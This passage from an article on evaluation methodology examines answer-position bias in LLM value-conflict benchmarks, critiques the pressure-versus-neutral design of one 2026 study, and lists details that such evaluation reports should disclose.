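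The same study shows why averaging over models can be misleading. Option position affected choices in all 18 model configurations that met the reporting criteria, but ten leaned toward the first option and eight toward the second. The median lean was only 2 points, while individual leans reached 16.

### What one value-conflict benchmark can detect

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 36 conflicts between basic human values, such as security and self-direction, with five versions of each conflict. In the neutral condition, the model wrote in its own words what the people in the story should do. In the pressure condition, it had to respond to an urgent message with a binding choice between Option A and Option B. A judge model then rated how strongly each reply reflected the two values.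 Under pressure, all ten models gave more priority to security and less to hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure).

The neutral condition prints no options, so answer-position bias can't affect it. The comparison between conditions is less reliable, because the pressure prompt adds both urgency and two printed options in a fixed order. In the benchmark's list of conflicts, power, achievement, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism are listed first, as Option A, and universalism, benevolence, security, conformity and tradition are listed second, as Option B. A preference for Option B would therefore raise security and lower hedonism even if urgency had no effect.

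Such a preference can't explain all the results, because achievement gained priority in nine models although it was always Option A, and tradition lost priority in nine although it was always Option B. But the preference could account for part of the change in any value. Zhang and colleagues also tried weaker and stronger pressure on Qwen3-Max and found similar shifts, with an average correlation of 0.84. This check doesn't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of position, because every version listed the same two options in the same order.

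The benchmark also can't detect whether the order in which a story introduces the two values affects the response, since no condition reverses that order. Two additions would make the pressure results much easier to interpret. One is to repeat the pressure prompt with the options swapped, which takes 180 more responses per model. The other is to ask for the same choice between two options without the urgent message.

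### What a report should state

Singh's proposed standard for comparing similar models asks researchers to declare a limit, test against it, report item-level changes, give the sample size required and release the individual answers. An evaluation of how a model weighs conflicting values should also cover order. Its report should state:

- the full prompts, with the order of considerations, the order of answers, the number of messages and any interim judgment;
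- the model version, dates, temperature and reasoning setting;
- the number of dilemmas, and separately the number of runs of each version;
- the signed order effect for each message format, with an interval that treats dilemmas rather than runs as the independent units;
- the flip rate together with the repeat disagreement;
- the results for each order as well as their average, and how the analysis counted refusals and verdicts that changed with the order;
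- for any claim that order has no effect, the largest effect considered negligible and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the data;
- where readers can find the individual answers.
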